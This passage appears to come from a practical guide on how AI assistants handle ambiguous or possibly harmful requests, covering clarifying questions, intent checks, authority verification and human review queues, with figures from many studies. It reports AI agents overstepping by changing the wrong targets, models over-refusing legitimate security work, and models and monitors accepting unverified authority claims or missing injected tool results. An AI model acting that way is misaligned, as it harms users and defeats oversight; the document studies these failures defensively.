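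All of this depends on the three probabilities, which models estimate poorly. Dutta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely*, tested a method that takes eight samples from a model to estimate the entropy over possible readings of a request, and asks a question if the entropy exceeds 0.5. This worked about as well as giving the model no guidance. Saparina and Lapata (2025), in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests*, also found that sampling a model repeatedly doesn't reveal the different readings of an ambiguous request. For refunds, the company can do better by taking the candidate orders from its database and estimating the probabilities from past cases.

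### How often agents guess

*Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested the coding agents Claude Code, Codex and OpenCode on routine software operations, such as deleting old branches of code or silencing an alert. The researchers wrote 32 versions of each of 69 tasks, varying how clearly the instruction stated the action, how precisely it identified the target, and whether a mistake would affect a shared or live system. The agents ran without confirmation prompts, and a program checked what they had changed.

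When the agents acted, they changed the wrong thing or did more than necessary in 56% to 68% of runs, depending on the agent and model. Unclear targets were the main cause of changes to the wrong thing. The agents were barely less willing to act when there were signs that a mistake would do wide damage. These error rates don't apply to ordinary work, because only 2 of the 32 versions stated both the action and the target in full.

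AM-Bench, published in October 2026, covers a wider range of tasks. Huang and colleagues wrote seven versions of each of 48 tasks, one with complete instructions and six with missing information. They ran each version three times on every combination of five models and four harnesses (the software that supplies a model with context and runs its tool calls), for 20,160 runs. The last column estimates how much the success rate would rise if every agent that asked a question then succeeded as often as it did with complete instructions.

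| Gap in the instructions | Completed the task | Kept the rules | Did both | Estimated gain from answers (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% | – |
| Goal ambiguous | 25.9% | 94.3% | 25.0% | 6.6 |
| Goal missing | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% | 24.1 |
| Context ambiguous | 30.4% | 91.7% | 27.8% | 6.6 |
| Context missing | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% | 9.6 |
| Constraints ambiguous | 72.3% | 46.6% | 33.7% | 3.1 |
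| Constraints missing | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% | 3.2 |

Nobody answered the agents' questions, so some tasks went unfinished because an agent sensibly stopped to ask. But with three of the harnesses, agents asked in only 8.5% to 10.7% of the runs with missing details, compared with 26.6% for the fourth, NullClaw. Ask rates varied about twice as much between harnesses as between models, so a company may be able to change how often its assistant asks without changing the model.

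When the constraints were missing, the agents finished as many tasks as usual but broke a rule every time. They could hardly have asked about rules nobody had mentioned, so the company should put its refund rules in the operator's instructions and have the refund tool enforce them.

A model that asked a question about every request would do well on a test made up only of unclear requests. AgentAbstain, published in July 2026, prevents this by pairing each task that the agent should carry out with a nearly identical one where it should refuse or ask a question. The agent scores only if it handles both tasks correctly. The best of 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro, handled both tasks correctly in 59.5% of 263 pairs, and Claude Opus 4.7 did so in 59.4%.

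The models averaged 51% on pairs with a missing detail, 39% on those with an ambiguous action and 33% on those with conflicting instructions. With conflicting instructions, they did 90% of the tasks they should have done but held back on only 41% of the others. They were no more careful when the task would change something than when it only asked for information. Along with Ji and colleagues' results, this suggests that a company can't count on a model to be more careful when a mistake would do more harm. The rule that refunds need an identified order should be in the application's code.

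### What happens when agents can ask

In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) removed one or two details from each task and let the models question a simulated user who knew the missing details. They counted a task as solved if at least one of three attempts succeeded. On 100 tool-use tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 solved 47% without questions and 78% with them, compared with 100% when the instructions were complete. On software repairs, GPT-5.2 asked questions in 81% of attempts, and its success rate rose from 69% to 91%. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in only 11% of attempts, and its success rate stayed at 79%. A model can therefore do well without asking and still fail tasks that a question would have helped it solve.

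The timing of the answer can matter too. In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) supplied the missing detail at set points in 84 of these tasks, whether or not the agent had asked. The table gives success rates on the tool-use tasks, again counting the best of three attempts.

| When the detail arrived | Missing goal | Missing input |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 80% | 57% |
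| After 10% of the work | 78% | 46% |
| After 30% | 50% | 36% |
| After 50% | 44% | 36% |
| After 70% | 39% | 32% |
| After 90% | 39% | 25% |
| Never | 40% | 33% |

An agent that doesn't know the goal may do all its early work towards the wrong result, whereas one that lacks a file name can still make progress and perhaps find the file. But each column averages fewer than 30 combinations of task and model, and results differed on the other two sets of tasks. The timing of the goal made no clear difference on simulated office work, and even a detail that arrived after 90% of the work was better than none on software repairs. The evidence supports asking about the goal first, but not a fixed deadline at 10% of the work.

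When asking was optional, the models asked late or not at all. In 100 sessions per model on the office tasks, GPT-5.2 asked clarifying questions in 52%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. When GPT-5.2 and Sonnet asked, their first question came about halfway through the session on average.

Pu and colleagues had tested the same three models on tasks from the same office simulation and found that they asked for clarification 87%, 79% and 32% of the time. The models rank in the same order, but the rates differ so much between the two studies that the choice of tasks or the setup must have a large effect. The company should therefore measure how often its own assistant asks, using requests that its staff have labelled as clear or unclear.

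### Prompting models to ask

The simplest remedy is to tell the model to ask a clarifying question whenever a request is ambiguous. Dutta and colleagues compared this with other approaches, using GPT-5.4 and a simulated user who had a particular meaning in mind and corrected wrong assumptions. The table shows averages per conversation on a test of general-knowledge questions. Irrelevant clarifying questions count for more the later they come in the conversation.

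| Guidance to the model | Wrong assumptions | Repeated questions | Irrelevant questions | Conversations with none of these |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.81 | 0.12 | 0.02 | 31.8% |
| Ask above an entropy threshold | 0.86 | 0.07 | 0.02 | 29.6% |
| Ask whenever the request is ambiguous | 0.28 | 1.83 | 0.91 | 24.6% |
| Tuned prompt | 0.68 | 0.15 | 0.11 | 39.5% |

The instruction to ask cut wrong assumptions by about two-thirds, but the model kept repeating itself, and conversations became more than twice as long. To write the tuned prompt, the researchers reviewed 600 conversations for recurring mistakes and added instructions to prevent them. The tuned prompt produced the most trouble-free conversations on all three tests, although the reviewed conversations came from those same tests.

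In these counts, a wrong assumption weighs no more than a repeated question. That is reasonable in a chat, where the user can correct the model, but a wrong refund may be hard to recover. For refunds, the company might accept the extra questions to get fewer wrong assumptions.

### Training models to ask

Developers can also train a model to ask, which requires a way to score its questions. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to assist an agent. After each tool call, it either asks the user a question or reports that there is no need to ask. Its reward is

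*R* = log *P*(goal | conversation, question, answer) − log *P*(goal | conversation),

averaged over the tokens of the goal, where *P* is the probability that the model gives to the user's true goal. If it doesn't ask, the probability stays the same and the reward is zero. If the answer leads it away from the true goal, the reward is negative.

The refund example shows why this teaches a model to seek information. If we ignore the averaging over tokens, the reward for the question that lists all three orders is log₂(1/0.7), or 0.51 bits, if the customer meant the first order, 2.32 bits if they meant the second, and 3.32 bits if they meant the third. The average of these rewards, weighted by the probability of each order, is 1.16 bits, which is the question's information gain. The model can therefore learn to ask informative questions without calculating entropy.

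The simulated user in training revealed details only in response to specific questions, so that vague ones would earn little reward. In tests with five different agents on retail and airline tasks, the trained model raised the success rate by an average of 3.7% and added only 0.3 steps per task. In a more detailed comparison, it asked 1.3 questions per task, down from 4.2 before training. The success rate was 17.8%, compared with 15.4% when no questions were asked, or about two more successful tasks in each domain. More than 80% of tasks still failed, so better questions solved only a small part of the agent's problems.

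*When and How Should an Agent Clarify?* (Li, Wu and Meng, 2026) describes CIGAsk, a September 2026 method that rewards the decision to ask separately from the quality of the question. The first reward scores the question by comparing how probable the correct answer is with and without the user's reply. This comparison uses a frozen copy of the model, because the scores would otherwise shift as the model learned. The second reward gives the model 0.3 points for asking about an ambiguous request and deducts 0.3 for failing to ask about one or for asking about a clear one. Answering a clear request directly earns no bonus.

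One test used a model with 7 billion parameters and questions about financial tables, such as "What was the operating loss carryforward amount?" when the table covered both 2018 and 2019. A model that was only prompted to ask clarifying questions asked for "more context", was given the same question again and answered incorrectly. The trained model asked which period the user meant and answered correctly.

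Overall, CIGAsk asked for clarification on 87.3% of ambiguous questions and 26.0% of clear ones. Without the second reward, it asked on only 17.1% of the ambiguous questions. Without the first, it asked on 76.3% of them, but its answers after asking were less accurate. A model trained with ordinary fine-tuning on example conversations never asked.

Asking about clear requests this often would be a problem for the company. If 5,000 of its 100,000 daily requests were ambiguous, a model with these rates would seek clarification on 4,365 of them and on about 24,700 clear requests. The number of unnecessary questions might be much lower in practice, since the same model asked for clarification on only 5.6% and 9.4% of questions in two general-knowledge tests. The method also needs training examples labelled for ambiguity, and Li and colleagues tested it only with a simulated user who always cooperated.

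### Too many questions, and bad ones

According to Pu and colleagues, asking a question interrupts the user, delays the work, and erodes the user's trust if it happens too often. To test whether a model would take these drawbacks into account, they told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer or that the user was a busy executive whom it should interrupt only to prevent a factual failure. Across 300 attempts, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the executive 124. Compared with asking nothing, this raised the share of steps it completed correctly by 25.6 percentage points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the executive. The average gain per question was therefore about twice as large for the first 124 questions as for the next 142.

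The most common fault was poor wording, mostly because a model had packed several questions into one. A judging model found wording problems in 45% of Gemini 3 Flash's attempts that included a question and in 97% of GPT-5.2's. A customer who is asked "Which order is it, what went wrong, and do you want a refund or a replacement?" may well answer only the last part. The assistant should first ask which order it is, since the order record may make some of the other questions unnecessary.

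A question is also useless if the user can't answer it. Vijayvargiya, Viswanathan and Neubig (2026) studied questions about incomplete reports of software bugs. Someone who reports a bug can usually copy an error message or give a version number, but probably doesn't know the order in which the program's internal components run. Similarly, a customer can say which item broke but may not know the warehouse's code for it.

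The researchers trained a small model, CLARITI, to ask relevant questions that users can answer. On 250 bug reports, an agent fixed 22.4% of the bugs with no questions and 41.6% with the full report. It fixed 35.6% when GPT-5 asked an average of 5.1 questions, and 36.8% when CLARITI asked 3.0. Without the reward for answerable questions in CLARITI's training, the figure fell to 24.4%, only two percentage points above the rate with no questions. The researchers attribute the drop to unanswerable questions cluttering the agent's context, but the share of questions that the judging model counted as answerable fell only from 37% to 34%, so something else may have contributed.

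### Answering every interpretation at once

An application can avoid asking a question by answering each likely reading of the request. If a customer with three orders asks when their order will arrive, the assistant can list all three delivery dates. This takes one message, and the customer can pick out the date they need.

Saparina and Lapata trained a model with 4 billion parameters to give up to five interpretations of a request and an answer for each. For example, the budget in "horror films and thrillers with a 20M budget" could apply to both genres or only to the thrillers, so the model writes a database query for each interpretation. During training, the model received a higher reward for covering all the valid answers to an ambiguous request, and a lower one for adding spurious answers to a clear request.

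The model found every valid answer to 61% of ambiguous questions about a text and 74% of ambiguous database requests. On the text questions, its answers scored 83.0 for similarity to the correct ones, while an earlier system that asked clarifying questions scored 75.1. But the two systems used different underlying models, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the approach. The model also gave too many answers to clear questions. Only 41% of its answers to clear questions about a text were correct, compared with 75% for clear database requests.

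This approach suits requests for information with a few short answers, when an extra answer adds only a little reading time. It doesn't suit irreversible actions. If the assistant refunded all three orders, at least two of the refunds would be wrong. The assistant can still use the list of interpretations to write its question. It can show the customer the date, contents and price of each order and wait for them to choose.

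## Asking about purpose when a request could be harmful

Asking a user about their purpose is less reliable than asking an honest customer which order they mean, because a user with a harmful purpose has a reason to lie. A customer who asks, "How do scammers usually take over accounts on your site?" may have received a suspicious email, or may be planning to take over somebody's account.

### Identical words from different users

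Xu, Ying and colleagues point out in *LLMs are Vulnerable to Malicious Requests with Indistinguishable Intent* (2026) that identical text can't reveal a difference in intent. If a worried customer and a criminal send the same request, a classifier that reads only the request must give both the same score. At best, that score matches the proportion of people sending that request who mean harm.

People also disagree about what a model should do with such requests. Xu and colleagues asked 95 people about seven requests that had a plausible everyday reason. They told respondents that refusing could turn away ordinary users and that answering could help malicious ones.

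| Request | Favoured answering | Unsure | Favoured refusing |
|---|---|---|---|
| How scammers get personal information, to prevent a leak | 56.9% | 28.4% | 14.7% |
| Common scams, to check whether parents have fallen for one | 53.7% | 32.6% | 13.7% |
| Gaslighting tactics, to recognise manipulation | 49.5% | 37.9% | 12.6% |
| How a burglar in the news carried out the crime | 47.4% | 29.5% | 23.1% |
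| How hackers broke into a website in the news | 23.2% | 42.1% | 34.7% |
| How someone made a bomb in a school laboratory | 12.6% | 21.1% | 66.3% |
| Names of pornographic sites, to block them for a child | 9.5% | 17.9% | 72.6% |

The parent who wanted to block websites met the most opposition, despite having a protective reason. Two-thirds of respondents said a model had refused a request of theirs that they considered legitimate. These are self-reports from a small sample, so they can't be used to estimate a false positive rate.

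### What honest users gain by explaining themselves

Zheng, Morgan and colleagues (2026), in *Useless but Safe?*, measured how much models help once an honest user explains their purpose. Their test, CarryOnBench, starts from 398 requests that look harmful but come from users with a harmless aim. In one, a user taking a marketing course asks how to impersonate a celebrity on social media.

For each request, the researchers listed the harmless information that would meet the user's real need, about 18 items on average. A language model played the user and followed a script of set moves. It could state a purpose, repeat the request with the purpose included, or switch to a related harmless topic. It could also push back, reword the request without explaining it, or say something empty such as "I see, okay." The scripts produced 5,970 conversations of 4 to 12 turns, which the researchers used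 to test 14 models. One judging model checked which of the listed items each answer supplied, and another rated the answer's harmfulness from 1 to 5, with 4 or more counting as harmful.

The models' first answers met only 10.5% to 37.6% of the user's need. By the end of the conversation, they had met 37.0% to 75.2% of it when there was at least one clarification, and 15.3% to 49.6% when there was none. The table gives results for seven of the models.

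| Model | Need met by first answer | Need met when the first message gave the purpose | Need met after clarification | First answer harmful | Any answer harmful in a clarified conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 20.2% | 45.9% | 49.9% | 7.9% | 12.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 31.4% | 63.2% | 65.4% | 4.3% | 22.4% |
| GPT-5-mini | 37.6% | 72.1% | 74.8% | 7.8% | 27.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 10.5% | 25.2% | 52.5% | 5.6% | 28.9% |
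| Llama 4 Maverick | 13.2% | 35.7% | 37.0% | 13.9% | 31.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23.2% | 52.1% | 57.4% | 18.1% | 51.6% |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 30.6% | 70.7% | 75.2% | 9.4% | 65.0% |

Every model became more helpful and also produced harmful content more often, but the increase in harm varied widely between models. Claude Haiku 4.5 met an extra 30% of the need with a small rise in harmful conversations, while more than half of Qwen3-Next's conversations went from safe to harmful. Part of the rise comes from comparing the harm in one answer with the harm in the worst of several, which gives longer conversations more chances to go wrong. Qwen3-Next's average harm score rose from 1.5 to 3.3 even without clarification, and to 3.9 with it.

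An outright refusal at the start gave no lasting protection. Conversations that included clarification ended with average harm scores between 3.0 and 3.3, whether the model had first refused or given most of the information.

The results also depended on how the user replied. When the user only stated a purpose, the next answer met 16.4 percentage points more of the need than that model's average, and its harm score was 0.32 higher. When the user repeated the request with the purpose included, the gain in help was similar, at 14.9 points, but the harm score rose by 0.84. When the user pushed back, help fell by 7.1 points and the answers were no safer.

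The simulated users volunteered their explanations, so these results show that models can use an explanation but not that they know when to ask for one. The users were also all designed to be harmless, but a criminal who typed the same sentences would get the same answers. The last column of the table is therefore a rough guide to what a competent liar could obtain.

### Whether a system prompt can improve the decision

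An operator might hope that an instruction to ask about unclear intent would make the model better at separating harmful requests from harmless ones. Gupta and Tanwisuth (2026), in *System Prompts Affect Response Bias More Than Discriminability in LLM Safety*, tested this with two measures from signal detection theory, the study of decisions made under uncertainty. Let *H* be the share of unsafe requests that a model refuses and *FA* the share of safe requests that it refuses. Then

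*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*FA*)

*c* = −½[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*FA*)]

Here *z*(*p*) is the point on a standard normal curve with a share *p* of the area to its left, so *z*(0.5) is 0 and *z*(0.84) is about 1. Discriminability, *d′*, measures how well refusals separate unsafe requests from safe ones. The response criterion, *c*, measures reluctance to refuse, so a lower value means more refusals of both safe and unsafe requests.

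Suppose a model refuses 84% of unsafe requests and 16% of safe ones, which gives a *d′* of 2 and a *c* of 0. A stricter prompt raises the two rates to 93% and 31%. The model now refuses more unsafe requests, but *d′* is still 2 and only *c* has changed, to −0.5. The stricter prompt has the same effect as lowering a classifier's threshold.

Gupta and Tanwisuth wrote 72 system prompts in eight families and tried them on 13 models, keeping the users' requests the same. Each family had its own priority:

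- answering directly
- refusing unsafe requests
- asking for clarification
- relying on evidence
- following higher-ranking instructions
- ignoring instructions inside quoted text
- giving safe partial help
- analysing harmful text without acting on it

The prompts mainly changed how readily the models refused. The average *c* was 0.553 with the "answer" prompts and 0.302 with the "refuse" prompts, and all 13 models moved in the same direction. Differences in *d′* were smaller and less consistent. *d′* was 2.28 with the "clarify" prompts, slightly worse than the 2.46 with the "answer" prompts. At a 10% refusal rate on safe requests, those scores would correspond to refusing 84% and 88% of unsafe ones. More detailed prompts also produced more refusals without reliably improving *d′*.

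The "clarify" prompts did make models ask more often. Clarifying questions made up 47.4% of responses under these prompts and 32.3% under the others. But when a request was unsafe, the researchers' calculation of *d′* counted any response except a refusal as a miss, even a sensible question. Nobody answered the questions either. The study therefore shows that telling a model to clarify doesn't improve its refusals, but not whether answers to its questions would have improved the final decision.

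The evidence on the newest models is limited. The ten open-weight models each received 850 requests, but GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro received only 28 to 30. Only eight of the 28 requests common to all the models were unsafe, so one changed response would move the refusal rate on unsafe requests by 12.5 percentage points. The main pattern held when the researchers left these three models out. A small model labelled the responses, and a human checker agreed with its label on only 72 of 105 responses.

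### Users who lie

The main objection to asking about purpose is that a malicious user can invent a good one. Suppose the company's assistant receives 1,000 ambiguous requests, 100 of them hostile, and asks each user why they want to know. As in the earlier cost example, all honest users give a satisfactory answer, and 20% of hostile users reveal themselves or give up. Of the 980 requests that remain, 80 are hostile, so the chance that a request is hostile falls only from 10% to 8.2%. By comparison, a check that honest users always pass and 95% of hostile users fail would leave five hostile requests among 905, or 0.6%.

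An unsupported claim can even make a model more likely to approve a harmful request, because some models treat the claim as evidence. In *Silence Is Endorsement*, Hu (2026) asked nine open-weight models to approve or refuse 754 harmful prompts. Adding an unsupported statement that the request was authorised raised the average approval rate from 15.6% to 29.8%. Labelling the statement as unverified lowered the rate only to 22.5%.

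Such labels also get lost as one part of an application passes information to another. Hu tested 40 risky actions, such as giving a contractor temporary access to a company's data. With the "unverified" label intact, three monitoring models approved at most 5% of them. After one small model summarised the request and another compressed the summary for storage, the monitors approved 57% to 81%. The label made the monitors cautious about safe requests as well as risky ones, and one monitor refused every safe request that carried it. When monitors were told to reject unverified claims, some still approved risky actions and others refused legitimate ones.

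A model's own questions can also lead it to accept a claim it first rejected. *Trust Me, I'm Your Developer* (Abbas and Xu, 2026) tested five models by telling each that the user was one of its developers. All five rejected the claim. Each model was then asked to test it with its own questions. Claude declined. ChatGPT wrote a quiz but concluded that the answers could show knowledge, not identity. Qwen, Mistral and Llama each wrote a quiz, marked the answers and accepted the user as a developer, although the answers drew on public information. This was a demonstration on a handful of conversations, and the accepted identity didn't unlock protected information or new permissions. Accepting a user's identity this way would be dangerous in an application that let the model's verdict control access.

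Other models are more likely to refuse when a user explains the purpose of a request, which hurts honest people. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 conversations from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the models refused 12.2% of them, counting unusably vague answers as refusals. The refusal rate was 43.8% for requests about securing a system and 34.3% for requests about analysing malware.

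Models refused requests more often when students mentioned authorisation, for example by saying that they were on the defending team. The refusal rate was 21.8% for these requests and 11.6% for the rest. Students may have mentioned authorisation mostly when a request was sensitive, which would explain some of the gap. But when the researchers reworded refused requests to remove the claim, the refusal rate on those tasks fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. Some of that drop may have come from trying again. The models date from 2024, so the exact rates are probably out of date.

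### Checking authority in the company's own systems

So claims of authority in a conversation can mislead a model in either direction. Campbell and colleagues note that real security teams use explicit, auditable authorisation tied to a role, and they argue that models should be able to take it into account. Abbas and Xu conclude that a separate security component must supply an authenticated identity, and that dialogue must never create or change it.

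*Can AI Judge You?* (2026) describes a hiring system in which an unauthorised user tells a model to shortlist a candidate. The model complied 65% of the time when the prompt contained nothing about the source of the instruction, and 6% of the time with role-based access rules in place. Marking the user's request separately reduced compliance further. The remaining failures are a reason to enforce such rules in ordinary software as well.

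For the company assistant, the login system should supply the user's identity and role, and each tool should check them before it runs. If an employee writes that their manager has approved a large refund, the refund tool should look for the approval in the company's records. The application can keep the claim as context, but it should store the claim's status in a separate data field that summarization can't change, as Hu advises.

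Checking a person's authority establishes what they may do, but not why they want to do it. A thief using a stolen account passes the same checks as its owner, and a dishonest employee may have the permissions needed to commit fraud. Narrow permissions limit the damage in both cases.

### Answers that are safe for either user

The assistant often doesn't need to know the purpose, because it can give an answer that helps an honest user but is of little use to a criminal. For the customer who asked about account takeovers, it could describe common warning signs and explain how to secure an account, while leaving out any details about weaknesses in the company's own checks.

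OpenAI trains models to do this with a method called safe completion. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, explain that earlier training taught models to comply or refuse based on the intent they inferred from a request, which made them sensitive to wording. For example, OpenAI's o3 gave full technical details for igniting a firework material when the question sounded neutral, but refused the same request when it was worded more bluntly.

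Safe completion judges the answer instead. During training, each answer receives a reward

*r* = *h* × *s*,

where *h* is its helpfulness and *s* its compliance with the safety policy, both from 0 to 1. Suppose a full answer to a risky question scores 0.9 for helpfulness and 0.1 for safety, a flat refusal scores 0.2 and 1, and a general explanation scores 0.6 and 1. The rewards are 0.09, 0.2 and 0.6, so the model learns to prefer the general explanation. The policy on illegal acts asks whether an answer would materially lower the barrier to harm. It permits a broad overview of how car thieves work, for example, but no practical instructions. If the user states a clear intent to cause harm, the model should refuse even general information.

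OpenAI compared two versions of a model that differed only in their safety training: one was trained to refuse and the other to give safe completions. On 2,000 prompts about illegal behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, compared with 87% for the refusal-trained model. They found the safe-completion answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's answer more helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which was trained to give safe completions, also beat o3 on both measures, though those models differ in many other ways. Reviewers still rated about a tenth of the safe-completion answers unsafe, so an operator should continue to check what the model writes.

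A builder needs a way to test whether an answer is bounded. Under the scoring guide in *WildSEEK* (2026), an answer fails if it leaves a reader who intends harm measurably closer to their goal. An incomplete answer can still fail if it gives part of a recipe or names a method, and adding a warning to use the information responsibly doesn't change the result.

Users seem to accept this kind of answer much better than a refusal. In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 participants rated 3,840 responses while playing users with harmless or harmful motives. General information without practical detail cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal, and the assigned motive made little difference overall. However, the participants were acting, and they liked full answers best even when playing a malicious user, so their preferences don't show which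 answers are safe. The partial answers were also deliberately vague, with no notice that anything had been left out. The company assistant should say that its answer is limited, so that an honest customer knows to look elsewhere for the rest.

Another option is to rewrite the request before the main model sees it. The customer's question could become "How can customers recognise and prevent account takeovers?" In *IntentionReasoner*, Shen, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained a guard model that sorts requests into four levels, from completely harmless to completely harmful. It rejects only completely harmful requests and rewrites borderline harmful ones to remove the dangerous part. With this guard in front of the small model Qwen2.5-7B, the average success rate of five jailbreak methods fell from 74.4% to 0.4%, though nobody had tuned those attacks to the guard.

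Shen and colleagues also report that the guard refused no harmless requests across six test sets. That figure counts only outright rejections, so a rewrite that removed what an honest user needed would not count as an error. For the guards they compared it with, they counted any wrong "unsafe" label as an error. They also used WildGuard both to reward safe rewrites in training and to score them in the test, which probably inflates the result. An application that rewrites a request should show the user the new version. Rewriting is also unsuitable for most actions, since the assistant can't make a fraudulent refund safe by changing the wording.

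### When to ask, and which answers count

A question about purpose is most useful when it helps an honest user narrow the request to something safe. Suppose an employee in the finance team asks the assistant for "a list of everyone who paid by bank transfer last month, with their contact details". The employee may need to reconcile payments, or may be collecting targets for fraud. The company could handle the request as follows:

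1. Check authority first. The application looks up the employee's role and permissions. If the role doesn't allow access to contact details, no explanation in the chat should unlock them.
2. Look for a response that is safe for anyone with that role. If it would satisfy most honest users, the assistant gives it without asking. This covers the customer's question about scammers.
3. Ask only if a truthful answer could lead to a different response that the company would accept. Here, someone who is reconciling payments needs amounts and reference numbers but no contact details. The assistant shouldn't ask if the request is plainly harmful, or if a lie could cause severe damage.
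4. Ask one neutral question about the task, such as "Do you need to match payments to orders, or to contact particular customers?" Questions such as "Are you authorised?" only invite a yes. The assistant should also ask before it refuses. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Same Request, Different Boundary*, found that models were less likely to help with an ambiguous security request when the conversation already contained a refusal of it.
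5. Apply fixed rules to the answer. The company should write these in advance, so that a persuasive story can't change them.

| User's answer | What the assistant may do |
|---|---|
| Narrows the request to a safe version | Carry out that version only |
| Gives a plausible purpose that nobody can check | Choose more relevant safe information, without adding risky detail or permissions |
| Claims a role or an approval | Look it up in the company's systems, and change nothing until it is confirmed |
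| States a harmful aim | Refuse and record the exchange |
| Avoids the question or only pushes back | Keep to the limited answer, or send the request to review if the stakes are high |

The assistant should normally ask about purpose only once. An honest user can usually explain the task in a sentence, and each further question gives a dishonest user another hint about which story would work.

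## Sending uncertain requests to trained reviewers

Some requests stay uncertain after the classifier has scored them and the user has explained them. For example, a customer says a parcel arrived broken, the score is in the middle, and nothing in the chat confirms this. The application can hold such a request for a reviewer, who may have evidence the model lacks, such as the courier's delivery photograph. The cost rule for thresholds determines which scores should go to review, but the company must still work out how many reviewers it needs and how often they are right.

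### Selective classification and learning to defer

In selective classification, a model decides a case only if its confidence reaches a threshold; otherwise it abstains and hands the case over. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea from Chow's 1970 rule to El-Yaniv and Wiener's 2010 formulation, which describes a trade-off between coverage and selective risk. Coverage is the share of cases the model decides itself, and selective risk is the share of those decisions that are wrong.

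Suppose a guard model receives 1,000 requests, classifies 800 of them and sends the rest to reviewers. If it gets 40 of the 800 wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. With a stricter threshold, it classifies 600 and gets 12 wrong, so coverage falls to 60% and selective risk to 2%. But reviewers, who also make mistakes, now have to decide 200 more requests.

| Coverage | Guard's errors | Total errors if reviewers get 10% wrong | Total errors if reviewers get 20% wrong |
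|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 40 | 60 | 80 |
| 60% | 12 | 52 | 92 |

The guard got 28 of those 200 requests wrong, or 14%, so handing them over helps only if reviewers do better than that.

Learning to defer takes this into account by also modelling when the person is more likely to be right. Such a model might send a refund claim to the fraud team, which can look up the delivery record, but decide an encoded request itself because a reviewer would find it no easier to judge. *To Defer or Not to Defer?* (Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues, 2026) credits the approach to Madras and colleagues in 2018 and Mozannar and Sontag in 2020. Learning to defer usually needs a record of past human decisions, which a new application doesn't have. *READY or Not* (2026) similarly tests the model and its human reviewers as one system.

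Faulkner, Akpinar and Dressman (2026), in *CorrectGuard*, measured the trade-off for three guard models. They trained other models to estimate whether a guard's verdict was correct, and tested them on 13 datasets, each time excluding the tested dataset from training. The guards' error rates ranged from 33% to 44% when every verdict was accepted. For Qwen3Guard 8B, using the best estimator, 36% of verdicts could be accepted at a 10% error rate, or 60% at a 20% error rate. If the company assistant sent the other 40% to reviewers, they would receive 40,000 requests a day. The real number should be much lower, since attacks are far more common in these datasets than in ordinary traffic.

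When attacks are rare, selective risk is as misleading as overall accuracy, because an assistant that passed every request would score well on both. The company should instead track the share of hostile requests that pass without review.

### Attacks that never reach a reviewer

A classifier can misclassify a new kind of attack with high confidence. If the attack looks more like the harmless examples in the classifier's training data than the harmful ones, it gets a score near zero and passes without review. Prompt Guard 2 misclassified injected tool results this way, and slightly widening the range of scores sent to reviewers would not have caught them.

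A second model that judges the first one's reliability has the same weakness. On unfamiliar datasets, such models' stated confidence differed from their actual accuracy by at least 20 percentage points on average. Their scores still helped rank verdicts, so Faulkner and colleagues recommend setting thresholds from measured error rates instead of stated probabilities.

Reviewers can discover these attacks only if they also check some requests that the classifier passed. If ten hostile requests pass each day among 98,000, a random daily sample of 200 would include one only about every seven weeks. The company should therefore sample more heavily from requests that led to a refund or an account change, and trace every confirmed loss back to the request that caused it.

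### Staffing the queue

If the company sends 2% of its 100,000 daily requests to review, reviewers receive 2,000 a day. At three minutes each, these take 100 hours. With six productive hours per person, the company needs 17 reviewers on duty, or about 24 full-time staff to cover seven days a week, before holidays and sickness. If 100 of the requests take 15 minutes instead of three because the reviewer has to call a supplier, the work rises to 120 hours a day and the company needs 20 reviewers on duty.

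Halving the band to 1% cuts the work to 50 hours and the team to nine, but the company must now pass or block the other 1,000 requests without review. Suppose ten of them are hostile, and the costs are still 5 for a review, 1,000 for passing a hostile request and 20 for blocking a legitimate one.

| Treatment of the other 1,000 requests | Daily cost |
|---|---|
| Review, if reviewers catch every attack | 5,000 |
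| Review, if reviewers catch 40% of attacks | 11,000 |
| Pass them all | 10,000 |
| Block them all | 19,800 |

Halving the band therefore saves money only if reviewers would catch fewer than half of those ten attacks.

The company can also shorten the queue by choosing cases more accurately. In *LLM Performance Predictors*, Bachar, Levi and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to predict whether a language model moderating online content had reached the right verdict. The predictor used the probabilities of the moderator's possible answers, the moderator's stated confidence and whether the moderator had reported unclear evidence or an unclear rule. When GPT-4o-mini moderated about 900 text items, this method sent 148 to people, compared with 331 under the best simple confidence measure. The published scores imply that the shorter queue contained about 105 of the moderator's 150 errors,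 and the longer one about 117.

The reported cost fell from $132 to $38, but the formula overstates the saving because it counts the benefit of each caught error twice. In this study, a review cost about 64% as much as an undetected error, so a queue saved money only if more than 64% of its items were errors. About 71% of the items in the shorter queue were errors, but only 35% of those in the longer one. The gains were also smaller on videos, and some models showed none. For the company assistant, a review costs a much smaller fraction of what a missed attack costs, so its queue can be worthwhile even if most of the requests in it are harmless.

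Busy days can also create backlogs that average workloads don't show. Seventeen reviewers can do 102 hours of work a day, only two more than a normal day requires. If 2,400 requests arrive on one day, 18 hours of work carry over, and clearing them takes nine normal days.

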